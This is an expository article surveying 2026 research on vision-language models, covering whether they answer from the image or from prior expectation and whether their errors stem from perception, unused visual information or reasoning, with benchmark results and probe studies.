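Not knowing a name can even make a model worse at comparing what it sees. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) marked a shape in one image and asked which of four shapes in a second image matched it. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes such as stars and circles, but 57.1% for random squiggles, even though the task didn't require naming them. When the researchers compared the model's internal vectors for the shapes directly, without training a probe, the most similar vector belonged to the right squiggle 86.1% of the time. The vectors therefore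 contained enough information to match most of the squiggles, but the model often failed to use it.

Writing a chain of thought lowered the score on squiggles to 37.7%, as the model described the shapes in words that didn't fit them. Teaching models made-up names for unfamiliar shapes improved their matching. Training them directly on matching helped even more, and the models then relied less on names. Shahgir and colleagues infer that VLMs can compare things visually, but learn to compare them by naming them because ordinary training rewards it.

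## Do models look at the image or answer from expectation?

Once a model recognises an animal as a puma, it can answer "four" to a question about its legs without counting them. That answer is right for almost every photograph of a puma, so it is poor evidence that the model looked at the legs. Test scores can also mislead when the wording of a question gives the answer away, because a model can then be right without the image. Researchers look for both problems by removing or altering the image while keeping the question the same.

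### Removing the image

To test whether a model uses an image, researchers compare its answers to the same question with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes these answers as M(x, q) and M(∅, q), where x is the image and q is the question. Researchers need many questions because they can't tell from a single correct answer whether the model used the image.

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) made testing models without images a widely known control. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, the text-only version of GeminiPro scored 42.9%, and the version that accepts images scored 44.4% with them. Guessing scored 22.1%. Some questions in popular benchmarks contained their own answer, such as one about the shape of a "round dirt circle". Others, such as one about the capital of Nebraska, needed only general knowledge. Developers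 had probably also trained some models on the test questions by accident. Without images, Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% on MMMU, 17.9 points more than the language model it was built on.

The study then built a cleaner benchmark, MMStar. It discarded every question that more than two of eight language models could answer from the text alone, and people chose 1,500 from the rest. GPT-4V scored highest at the time, with 57.1%.

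The problem persists with newer models. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Lucky guesses account for some of this, since on questions with four options, a model that scores 50% with images and guesses at random without them still keeps half its accuracy. But the figure for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and guessing can't explain the upper end.

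Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outscored every leading VLM, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain patterns that their writers hadn't noticed.

A model's score without the image also depends on how researchers remove it. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. When they left it out without comment, models often described an image that didn't exist. If researchers filter out only the questions that models answer correctly when explicitly asked to guess, they will probably keep some that models can answer without looking.

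A high score without images is a fault in the benchmark. It doesn't show that a model ignores an image when it has one.

### Covering the object in question

A benchmark can pass this control and still be a weak test of whether models use the relevant part of an image. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on several benchmarks, mainly POPE, a yes-or-no test of whether models report objects that are absent. The models scored 94% to 98% with the full image and 50% to 57% without it, so they depended on the image. But they still scored 85% to 89% with half the image blacked out, and 76% to 81% with three quarters blacked out. Deleting a random 75% of the visual tokens lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5 by only about 3%. The encoder had already mixed information across patches by then, so the remaining tokens may have carried some of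 the deleted tokens' information.

These scores understate the loss. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, and the right answer to these is still "no" however much of the image is blacked out. If a model answers all of these correctly and its overall accuracy is 80%, it recognises only 60% of the objects that are present.

Lan and colleagues therefore used the questions about objects that were present and altered only the object in the image. They blacked out the object along its exact outline, blacked out a box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something unrelated. The table shows how often, in percent, models still answered that the object was there.

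| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |

Answering "yes" after an object has been blacked out is often reasonable, since a black patch in the shape of a chair is decent evidence of a chair. Replacing the object is a better test, and the models were wrong 27% to 63% of the time on that test. Some of these errors probably come from the surroundings, which can suggest an object that isn't there.

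An unchanged answer can also conceal a change in the model's confidence. Lan and colleagues measured the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

If "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers, a margin of 5 means a 99% probability of "yes" and a margin of 1 means 73%, so the answer is "yes" in both cases. Covering or replacing the object lowered the margins, but they mostly stayed above the margins measured without an image.

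The models rarely answered "unknown" when they couldn't tell. When Lan and colleagues offered it as a third answer and removed the image, six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3 chose it 11% of the time. Under heavy visual noise, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3 chose it in about 80% of cases, but the other five seldom did.

### Changing the detail that decides the answer

Blacked-out images are unlike ordinary photographs. *VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 687 pairs of complete images. The same question is asked about both images in a pair, but the correct answers differ. The images might differ in the number of objects, a printed value, an object's position or the angle of a mirror. A program drew 515 of the pairs, and an image generator made the other 172 by editing existing puzzles.

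Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which a model gets both images right. The collapse rate measures how often a model fails to update its answer:

collapse rate = (pairs with one right answer and the same answer to both images) / (pairs with at least one right answer)

Suppose one image in a pair shows five mugs and the other shows four. A model that answers "five" both times has collapsed. A model that answers "five" and then "three" has also failed the pair, but it hasn't collapsed, because its answer changed with the image.

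The table gives results, in percent, for 9 of the 24 models. For the first two columns of figures, the model received the images in separate conversations. For the last column, it answered a question about the original image and then received the edited one in the same conversation.

| Model | Pair accuracy | Collapse rate | Pair accuracy, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 | 69.1 |
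| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.2 | 6.8 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 10.1 | 76.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 | 52.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.5 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 26.5 | 47.7 | 19.9 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 | 31.0 |

The best models of mid-2026 updated their answers far more reliably than GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate despite modest pair accuracy, which may be partly because blank replies don't count as collapses.

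An earlier answer can become an expectation. Qwen3.6-Plus lost 31 points when both images appeared in the same conversation, and it often repeated its first answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed, and GPT-4o improved.

Zhu and colleagues checked whether the models were reacting to any edit at all. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the edits that mattered and 2% of edits of the same size elsewhere in the image. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 81% and 40%, so its answers are partly unstable. Models collapsed most often when the edit was small, as we would expect if they sometimes miss the change altogether. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that poor perception, as well as a language prior, can cause a collapse.

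### Five-legged pumas and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered familiar subjects so that the images contradicted prior knowledge. They used an image generator to give 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third. They also changed brand logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They added or removed a star or stripe on national flags, a row or column on game boards, and single pieces in the starting position of chess. Another group of images contained optical illusions, and a final group contained grids in which one cell breaks the pattern.

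Five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the test images, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Average accuracy drops to 11% without the illusions, which raise it because they have yes-or-no answers and about half of them are unaltered. On animals, the models were right 2% of the time.

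For one of the animals, a puma, all five models answered "four" both for the normal version and for the version with five legs. The correct answer for the normal puma gives no reason to think that a model counted the legs, because a model that only recognised the species and recalled how many legs it has would be about as likely to give that answer. The altered puma distinguishes counting from recall, because counting gives five and recall gives four.

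People who saw an altered animal for two seconds mostly counted, and gave the right number 94% of the time. When they saw it for only a fifth of a second, they were right half the time and gave the usual number much more often, so people also rely on expectation when they have little time to look.

Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the image raised average accuracy by only 1.9 points, and asking them to double-check the answer raised it by only 2.7. Removing the background that identified the subject helped much more, raising accuracy from 17% to 38% and reducing the share of usual answers from 76% to 35%. For animals, this meant cropping the picture to the legs. The crop also shows the model where to look, so hiding the species may not account for the whole gain.

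Vo and colleagues conclude that when a model sees a mammal with five legs, the encoder detects the extra leg but the language model overrides it. A probe on the encoder of a small LLaVA-OneVision model distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals 95% of the time. The full model was right half the time, because it almost always answered "four". However, the five-legged images had gone through an extra round of editing, and the probe may have learned to detect traces of it. The model also scored only 66% at telling four plain rectangles from five. There is no usual number of rectangles, so some of its errors must come from weak counting.

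Vo and colleagues found similar evidence when they showed o4-mini labelled examples of normal and altered animals and told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. It then gave the usual number in 13% of answers, down from 97%, but most of its new answers were also wrong, and its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%, so expectation accounted for a much larger share of its errors.

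Of the later models that Vo and colleagues tested, Grok 4 scored 18% and GPT-5 scored 31%. GPT-5 got 85% of the questions about chess pieces right but only 5% of those about animals. Models trained to point at objects did much better on animals. Moondream, which has just 2 billion parameters, scored 74%, and the largest Molmo model scored 90% when it marked the legs before answering.

### CounterCount: small numbers and newer models

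*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested the same conflict with 554 pairs of generated images and more recent models. The pairs cover 379 subjects, such as a rabbit with four ears or a car with six wheels. Most of the numbers are small, so poor counting is less likely to explain the errors. Each question has four options, including the usual number and the true one.

Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on normal images and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are based on the majority vote of 25 people per image, all of whom had passed a trial that included altered images, so they knew to expect them.

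If the models had chosen their wrong answers at random, a third of those answers would have been the usual number, but 77% were. Models did worst on images with a part removed, giving the usual number for about 65% of them, compared with 22% to 36% of images with parts added.

A simple calculation shows how much recall could contribute to the scores. Suppose a model recalls the usual number for a share r of the images and counts the parts in the rest, with accuracy c. Recall is always right on normal images and always wrong on altered ones, so

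accuracy on normal images = r + (1 − r)c

accuracy on altered images = (1 − r)c

The difference between the two is r. With the average scores, r is 42% and c is about 85%. That value of r is close to the 39% of answers on altered images that gave the usual number. The calculation assumes that counting is equally hard in both sets, which isn't quite true because many altered images have more parts to count.

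The effect of larger numbers is further evidence that the models rely on recall. On altered images, accuracy fell from 69% for two parts to 20% for seven or more. On normal images, it didn't decline as the number of parts rose. If the models had been counting in both cases, they should have made more errors with larger numbers in both.

Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, had the highest score on normal images, 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma 4 31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%) did better on altered images, where GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below Gemma. All the models answered without a chain of thought, and the test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

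Alzahrani and colleagues think the models quickly recognise the subject, recall how many parts it usually has, and give too little attention to the parts in the image. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture rather than the name must trigger the recall. Two of the models also gave the parts 20% to 35% more attention when their answer was right.

The team tried four corrections, each aimed at a piece of this explanation:

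| Change | Gain on altered images (points) |
|---|---|
| Everything except the counted parts is blurred | 4.3 |
| A warning that some images have unrealistic numbers of parts | 4.3 |
| A chain of thought (four models) | 3.8 |
| More attention to the counted parts (14 open models) | 3.3 |

The last of these multiplied the weight of the relevant visual tokens by 2 or 3 in selected attention heads. It requires knowing where the parts are, and the reported result is the best of 12 settings for each model, so it is a diagnostic tool and not a practical remedy. All four gains support the explanation, but they are small next to the 42-point gap between normal and altered images and leave most of it unexplained. Blurring often left the subject recognisable from the shape of a leg or a feather.

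### Does this matter in ordinary use?

One argument for relying on expectations is that they usually help and that five-legged pumas don't exist. Suppose one dog in a thousand has lost a leg. A model that always says dogs have four legs is wrong once in a thousand photographs, while a model that counts legs with 95% accuracy is wrong 50 times. A dog photographed from the side may also show only three legs, even though the right answer to how many it has is still "four". Training on ordinary photographs probably rewards models for filling in what isn't visible.

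The reply is weaker when the question is meant to find exceptions. If a factory uses a model to check that toy cars have four wheels, and one car in a thousand is missing a wheel, a model that always answers "four" is 99.9% accurate but never finds a faulty car. Missing parts are also more common in real life than extra ones, and they are the type of change that models in CounterCount overlooked most.

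Scores on altered images don't measure how often models miscount in everyday photographs, because researchers chose subjects for which the usual answer would be wrong. Most of the images are also synthetic, and generated animals may differ from real ones in ways that affect the models. Many everyday questions involve no strong expectation. A shelf has no usual number of mugs, for example, so a model can't recall the answer. VisualFLIP is more relevant to such questions, because knowing what kind of object an image shows is seldom enough to solve its puzzles.

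## Is an error one of seeing, of using what was seen, or of reasoning?

A model that answers "four" for a five-legged puma may have lost the fifth leg in the image encoder, or the language model may have received the information and not used it. Ordinary errors can also have more than one possible cause. Suppose a shelf holds five mugs, two of them chipped, and a model says that only one is. Information about one chip may have been lost before it reached the language model, for example when the software shrank the photograph. The visual tokens may have contained both chips, but the language model may not have used the information about one of them. Or the model may have identified both chips and then made a reasoning mistake, such as skipping a mug in its own list.

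A better encoder or a larger image would help only with errors of seeing. To tell the three kinds of error apart, some researchers change the model's input and record which errors disappear, a method that works even with closed models. They have mostly attributed errors to perception. Others probe open models for the missing information, and have mostly attributed errors to the language model not using what the encoder supplied.

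### Describing each image first

Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected that VLMs fail these puzzles mainly because they misread the grids, although many people treat ARC as a test of pure reasoning. The researchers point out that people also find the puzzles much harder when the grids appear as rows of numbers, even though the rule is the same.

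The test used three sets of similar puzzles. Normally, a model receives all the images of a puzzle and answers. In the two-stage version, it first describes each image separately, then solves the puzzle using both the images and the descriptions. Because it describes one image at a time, no description can reveal what the images have in common, which the model has to work out itself. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved.

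| Puzzles | Model | Images only | With its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC: small grids | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO: which drawings share a concept | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
| ACRE: which objects make a board light up | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |

When LLaVA-1.5 solved the ACRE puzzles from descriptions written by GPT-4o, its score rose to 82.5%, not far below the 93.0% GPT-4o scored alone. LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the reasoning in these puzzles when given accurate descriptions. However, the reasoning in ACRE is fairly simple, and GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles with its descriptions.

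Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on a sample of 200 puzzles and classified each failure by the first step that went wrong. They classed about 80% of failures as perception errors. By their counts, 103 of the 120 failures on the images-only version were perception errors.

Assigning a failure to its first faulty step hides any later errors. If a model misreads a grid and would also have missed the rule, the failure counts as perceptual. With descriptions, perception errors fell from 103 to 62 but reasoning errors doubled from 17 to 34, which suggests that the models often misread puzzles they could not have solved anyway.

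Reading a chain of thought is also an imperfect way to label errors. For *MMErroR*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) collected 1,997 chains of thought into which GPT-5 had inserted a single error of perception, knowledge, comprehension or reasoning. Reviewers removed cases where the type of error was ambiguous, but human experts still named the right type only 76% to 90% of the time. The best of 12 models, Gemini 3 Pro, did so 67% of the time. Natural errors are probably harder to label, because one often leads to another.

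### Replacing the diagram with a correct description

A model's description of a diagram can repeat the model's misreadings, so *Lost in Perception* (Jaiswal, Uppalapati and colleagues, 2026) used descriptions written by people. It tested five models on problems from three physics and two geometry benchmarks. The models received the question alone, with its diagram, or with a description in place of the diagram. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five models.

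| Benchmark | Question alone | With the diagram | With the model's own description | With a human description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason (physics) | 29 | 29 | 34 | 39 |
| PhysUniBench (physics) | 34 | 35 | 39 | 37 |
| SeePhys (physics) | 23 | 27 | 25 | 32 |
| Geometry3K (geometry) | 13 | 47 | 42 | 73 |
| OlympiadBench (geometry) | 29 | 32 | 34 | 32 |

Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that perception is the main bottleneck. The results for Geometry3K support this, since human descriptions of the diagrams removed about half of the errors. Geometry3K consists of school problems that a model can seldom solve without the diagram. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, however, two thirds of the answers were still wrong after people had described the diagram correctly. In physics, the models did almost as well without the diagram as with it, so a better description could help less.

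The human descriptions may also contain some of the reasoning. The researchers count recognising the principle a diagram illustrates as perception, and they check the models' descriptions for a correct scientific explanation as well as for correct objects and values. If a description of a pulley also explains which forces balance, part of its benefit comes from that explanation.

A model's answers can also change for reasons unrelated to perception. When given a human description, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 54% of the geometry problems it had previously failed. That alone would have raised its accuracy from 65% to about 84%, but its accuracy rose only to 67%, so it must have failed many problems that it had solved from the diagram. The descriptions may have left something out, or the model's answers may vary between attempts, in which case it would have solved some of the 54% without a description.

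The same applies to a more striking result, that diagrams can hurt performance. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B received the diagrams as well as the text on PhysUniBench, it failed 46% of the problems it had solved from the text alone. Some of its correct text-only answers were probably lucky ones that it couldn't repeat. The PhysUniBench paper is also inconsistent about Gemini's two scores, giving 33.2% and 44.0% in opposite order in different places.

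A model can describe an image incorrectly and still answer correctly. A judge accepted only 21% of Gemini's descriptions of the Geometry3K diagrams as fully correct, yet Gemini solved 77% of the problems from the diagrams. *Do You See Me* (Kanade and Ganu) similarly found that 29% of a leading model's correct answers on a set of reasoning problems contained perception errors. Studies that examine only wrong answers miss these errors.

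### Repairing errors from both sides

The experiments so far improve perception and treat whatever remains as a failure of reasoning. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perception or Reasoning?*, improve each ability in turn. Their method, Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), has three steps:

1. The model under test answers a benchmark's questions, and the researchers keep only its errors.
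2. A stronger model describes each image in detail without seeing the question. The tested model answers again, once from this description alone and once from the image and the description together. If either answer is right, better perception has repaired the error.
3. The tested model describes the image itself, again without seeing the question, and the stronger model answers from that description. If the answer is right, better reasoning has repaired the error. The stronger model must also be able to answer correctly from the image, so that the test leaves out questions that are beyond it.

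Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna both served as the stronger model, and a repair with either of them counted. If F is the set of errors, P the errors that better perception repairs and R the errors that better reasoning repairs, then

perceptual headroom = |P| / |F|

reasoning headroom = |R| / |F|

reasoning index = |R| / |P ∪ R|

The index is the share of all repairable errors that better reasoning can repair.

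Suppose a model makes 100 errors. Better perception repairs 50 of them and better reasoning repairs 30, including 20 that either would repair. The perceptual headroom is 50% and the reasoning headroom is 30%. Together the two repair 50 + 30 − 20 = 60 errors, so the reasoning index is 30/60, or 50%. Only better perception repairs 30 of the errors, only better reasoning repairs 10, and neither repairs the other 40. It would therefore be wrong to call half the errors perceptual and the rest failures of reasoning.

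The 20 errors that fall in both groups don't have a single cause. A stronger reasoner could find the answer from the model's own description, so the model had picked up the necessary facts. But the model could also find the answer itself when given a clearer description.

Yang and colleagues applied PARA to four open models and 17 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of errors that each change repaired, for two of the models and five of the benchmarks.

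| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-4B: better perception | Qwen3-VL-4B: better reasoning | Gemma-3-27B: better perception | Gemma-3-27B: better reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerceptionBench | 42 | 13 | 35 | 16 |
| BLINK | 54 | 24 | 61 | 39 |
| MME | 38 | 47 | 79 | 51 |
| MMMU | 46 | 57 | 47 | 54 |
| MathVista | 15 | 6 | 18 | 9 |

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed *PerceptionBench* to test elementary visual abilities because other benchmarks often mix perception with other skills. As expected, better perception fixed far more errors on it than better reasoning did. On MMMU, which has college-level questions, better reasoning fixed slightly more. On MME, a broad test of perception and cognition, better reasoning helped Qwen more and better perception helped Gemma more. A benchmark's name or purpose is therefore not enough to determine what limits a particular model on it.

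MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with charts, diagrams and other images. Yet for all four models, better perception repaired more errors (15% to 24%) than better reasoning did (6% to 9%). Yang and colleagues infer that failures on a reasoning benchmark may not be mainly failures of reasoning. But their figures also imply that neither change repaired about 74% to 82% of the errors. Some of these questions may have been too hard for the tested model even with a good description, or the descriptions may have left out an important detail. The scoring also required an exact match with the official answer, so some correct answers in the wrong form may have counted as errors. The result shows that perception matters more among the errors PARA can repair, which are a minority here.

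The samples were also small, with 200 questions per benchmark. If a model gets 70% right, it makes only 60 errors, and the 9-point difference for Qwen3-VL-4B on MathVista would be about five questions.

PARA probably also favours perception somewhat as the explanation for errors. With two stronger models and two ways of answering, the tested model has four chances to correct an error in step 2, but only two in step 3. On a question with four options, random guessing gives at least one correct answer 68% of the time in four attempts and 44% of the time in two. Letting the tested model simply answer again four times would show how many of the corrections come from the extra attempts.

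Step 3 also assumes that a model's description contains what the model has seen. Yang and colleagues checked this by having each model answer from its own description instead of the image. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, and a model's scores under the two conditions were closely correlated across benchmarks (R² = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect linear fit). These results support the assumption for average accuracy but are weaker evidence for individual questions, because a description can correct some answers while making about as many others wrong.

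### Reinforcement learning improves perception less

Developers often train VLMs with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a question several times and is trained to make the successful attempts more likely. Yang and colleagues compared the gains from this training with PARA's measurements of the same models before it. The gains were smaller on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom and larger on those with a higher reasoning index. This held for two model sizes and two training algorithms.

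Standard reinforcement learning improved scores more on MATH-Vision, which consists of mathematics problems with diagrams, than on PerceptionBench. On MATH-Vision, Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 13.5% to 18.1% and Qwen3-VL-4B from 30.3% to 37.1%. On PerceptionBench, the smaller model fell from 22.7% to 21.3% and the larger one rose from 24.8% to 25.7%.

The proposed explanation is that the reward depends on the final answer, so it can change where a model attends in the image only indirectly, through the words the model writes. If an attempt fails because of an arithmetic slip, the training may also discourage attention that was on the right part of the image. To test this, the researchers added a signal that directly pulled the attention of failed attempts towards that of the best attempt at the same question. The PerceptionBench scores then rose to 24.4% and 27.9%, which are modest gains in the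 predicted direction.

Yang and colleagues present the link between headroom and gains as a trend across benchmarks, not as a prediction for any single task. The link may also depend partly on the training questions, many of which were about mathematics and may have resembled some benchmarks more than others.

### Every fact right and the answer still wrong

Pure failures of reasoning occur, and they are easiest to observe when the images are simple to read. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, showed models a grid of up to eight cards. Each card listed an item's cost, weight, colour, type and compatible items. The model had to choose a set of items that stayed within the budgets and met all the other rules.

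Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown one card at a time, but with eight cards it chose a valid set only 19.75% of the time. When it received the same facts as text, which removes the visual task, it was right 33.5% of the time. The image made the problem harder, but about two thirds of the answers were still wrong without it.

Reading eight cards at once is harder than reading one, so Dai and colleagues also asked about each fact while showing the model the whole grid. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered all of these questions correctly for 362 of 400 grids, yet it chose a valid set for only 5.8% of those 362. Working out which items to pick was also harder than finding them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right items 97.5% of the time when the prompt described them, but chose a valid set only 12.25% of the time when it had to work out the items itself.

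Errors in perception may still have contributed to the failures. A model that gives the right price when asked for it may not use that price correctly when considering several cards at once. The tested models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better at such a puzzle. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model which can answer every question about the parts of an image can also combine the answers.

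### Looking for the evidence inside the model

If a better description fixes an error, the visual tokens may have lacked the information, or the model may have failed to use information they contained. Only examining the model's internals can distinguish these two cases. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) did this for LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using about 6,000 photographs and questions about an object's colour, material or shape, such as "What is the color of the traffic light?"

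The VELens probe applies the language model's output layer, which normally scores candidates for the next word of an answer, to the vectors of visual tokens. For a yellow car, VELens calculates the share of other colour names that rank below "yellow" at each patch showing the car, then averages this share across those patches. It repeats the calculation at every layer, and a small classifier is used to determine from these scores whether the model has encoded the colour. A second probe tests whether the model has encoded the car's location, and the evidence counts as present only if both probes find it. In these models, the visual tokens come before the question and can't be influenced by it, so the highly ranked words reflect the image, not the question's wording.

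The probes scored a randomly chosen true attribute higher than a randomly chosen false one about 95% of the time for LLaVA and 91% for Qwen. They also detected the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

Since the probes make mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues also calculated bounds on the true share. They altered each photograph in two ways that preserve the right answer. Adding noise to the object makes the evidence weaker, and blurring everything around the object makes it stand out more. Let u be the true share of errors for which the model had encoded the evidence. The probes detect evidence in a share d of the errors with the original photographs, d₋ with the noise and d₊ with the blurred surroundings. Then

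1 − (1 − d) / (1 − d₋) ≤ u ≤ d / d₊

Suppose a model makes 100 errors. The probes find the evidence in 80 of them, but in only 50 after the researchers add noise and in 90 after they blur the surroundings. The lower bound is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 60%, and the upper bound is 0.8/0.9 = 89%. The lower bound follows from the 20 original errors in which the probes find nothing. If the probes find nothing at least half the time when the evidence is missing, at most 40 errors can lack it, because 40 would already account for all 20 cases. At least 60 errors must therefore have it.

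With the real data, the lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Veikherman and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is using visual information rather than encoding it.

The lower bound depends on the assumption that the probes find nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing as when the object is noisy. This could fail if the probes pick up associations. If a model recognises a banana but hasn't encoded its colour, "yellow" may still rank above the other colours because bananas are usually yellow. Heavy noise would hide the banana itself, so the probes couldn't pick up this association. They would then find evidence more often for a clear photograph whose colour the model hasn't encoded than for a noisy one, and the calculated bound would be too high.

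The labels may also inflate the figures. The researchers merged detailed labels into a few options, so that "beige" became white and "octagonal" became triangular. A model that calls a beige sofa brown, or an octagonal sign square, is therefore marked wrong. The probes learned these rules from labelled examples, but the models had no chance to learn them, so some of the "unused" evidence may reflect a disagreement about names.

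A further experiment offers some support for the conclusion. The researchers multiplied the attention from the question's words to the target object by about seven. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found evidence and 12% of the others. If the probes were only picking up noise, the two figures should have been about the same. But most of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to the object explains only some of them. The change also made nearly 5% of the correct answers wrong, and it requires knowing where the object is.

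The study leaves out the kind of question that is hardest for models in crowded scenes. The researchers removed photographs that showed several objects of the same kind with different attributes, so the models never had to distinguish, for example, one mug from another.

### Does the encoder capture where things are?

*Encoded but Unused* required the encoder to capture only colours, materials and shapes. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested more abilities in *Response Wide Shut?* and concluded that the encoder is at fault for one of them, spatial arrangement. They trained probes on the outputs of the encoder and the connector, then compared the probes' results with the model's written answers. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent.

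| Task | Probe on the encoder | Probe after the connector | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming everyday objects | 96.8 | 95.8 | 90.2 |
| Naming dog breeds | 91.9 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Counting one to four objects | 93.0 | 94.0 | 81.0 |
| Above, below, left or right | 50.2 | 51.0 | 63.0 |

For the first three tasks, the information is present after the connector but missing from the answer. The loss is greatest for dog breeds, which appear in only 0.17% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data. This fits Zhang and colleagues' earlier finding that LLaVA seldom correctly names classes that are rare in its training data.

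Unlike the other rows, the last row suggests that the encoder captures arrangement poorly, since the probe scores about 50% and guessing would score 25%. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's training data, in which few captions describe spatial relations. They suggest that the language model partly compensates because about 35% of LLaVA's fine-tuning data concerns such relations.

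This explanation must be incomplete. A larger LLaVA-1.5 answered 74% of the spatial questions correctly, although the probe on its encoder again scored only about 50%. A language model without the image scored 25.6%, so the answers didn't come from guessing likely arrangements. The language model can't recover spatial information that the encoder and connector have lost, so the encoder's output must have contained far more about position than the probe found.

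This is probably because the probe used the average of all the patch vectors. Averaging preserves the information that an image contains a dog and a bench, but loses most of the information about which patches showed which. It also discards the order of the visual tokens, and Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that the language model uses this order to rebuild the layout. In the study of coloured cubes, probes that averaged the patches also missed counts that a better probe could recover.

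Newer evidence also suggests that some errors arise in the language model. *CueClash* (2026) tested how well models judge three-dimensional arrangements and had them draw maps of the scenes. In Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on the language model's internal vectors recovered far more of the picture's spatial information than the models' maps showed. Some of this difference may come from the difficulty of reporting a scene as a map.

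### Why the methods disagree

Tests of a model's outputs mostly find errors of perception, while tests of its internal states mostly find visual evidence that the model had but did not use. Both findings can be true of the same errors. The table shows what each kind of test would be expected to find in the earlier example, where a model reported only one of two chipped mugs.

| What went wrong | Does a better description repair it? | Does a stronger reasoner repair it from the model's own description? | Does a probe find the missing chip? |
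|---|---|---|---|
| The chip vanished when the software shrank the photograph | Yes | No | No |
| The visual tokens contain the chip, but the answer ignores it | Yes | Only if the description mentions the chip | Yes |
| The model registered both chips but reasoned badly | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |

In the second case, a study that supplies better descriptions classifies the error as one of perception, while a study that uses probes classifies it as a failure to use evidence the model had encoded. It is an error of seeing only if seeing means being able to report the chip, not just encode it.

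Some of the disagreement comes from the descriptions themselves. A model that describes a shelf without knowing the question may write "five mugs, some with minor damage", which is true but doesn't help count the chipped ones. PARA would then find that better reasoning doesn't help, although the model may have encoded both chips. Some details, such as the exact course of a tangled line, are also hard to put into words. Even on PerceptionBench, neither a better description nor a stronger reasoner corrected more than half of the errors.

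Probes can also err in the opposite direction. A probe learns one narrow task from labelled examples, while a language model has to answer any question about the image. The probe may therefore learn to read information in a form that the language model never learned to use. This may also explain the hidden counts of Go stones. It is still a failure to use the evidence, but more attention to the object won't necessarily help, because the model may need further training to read that information.

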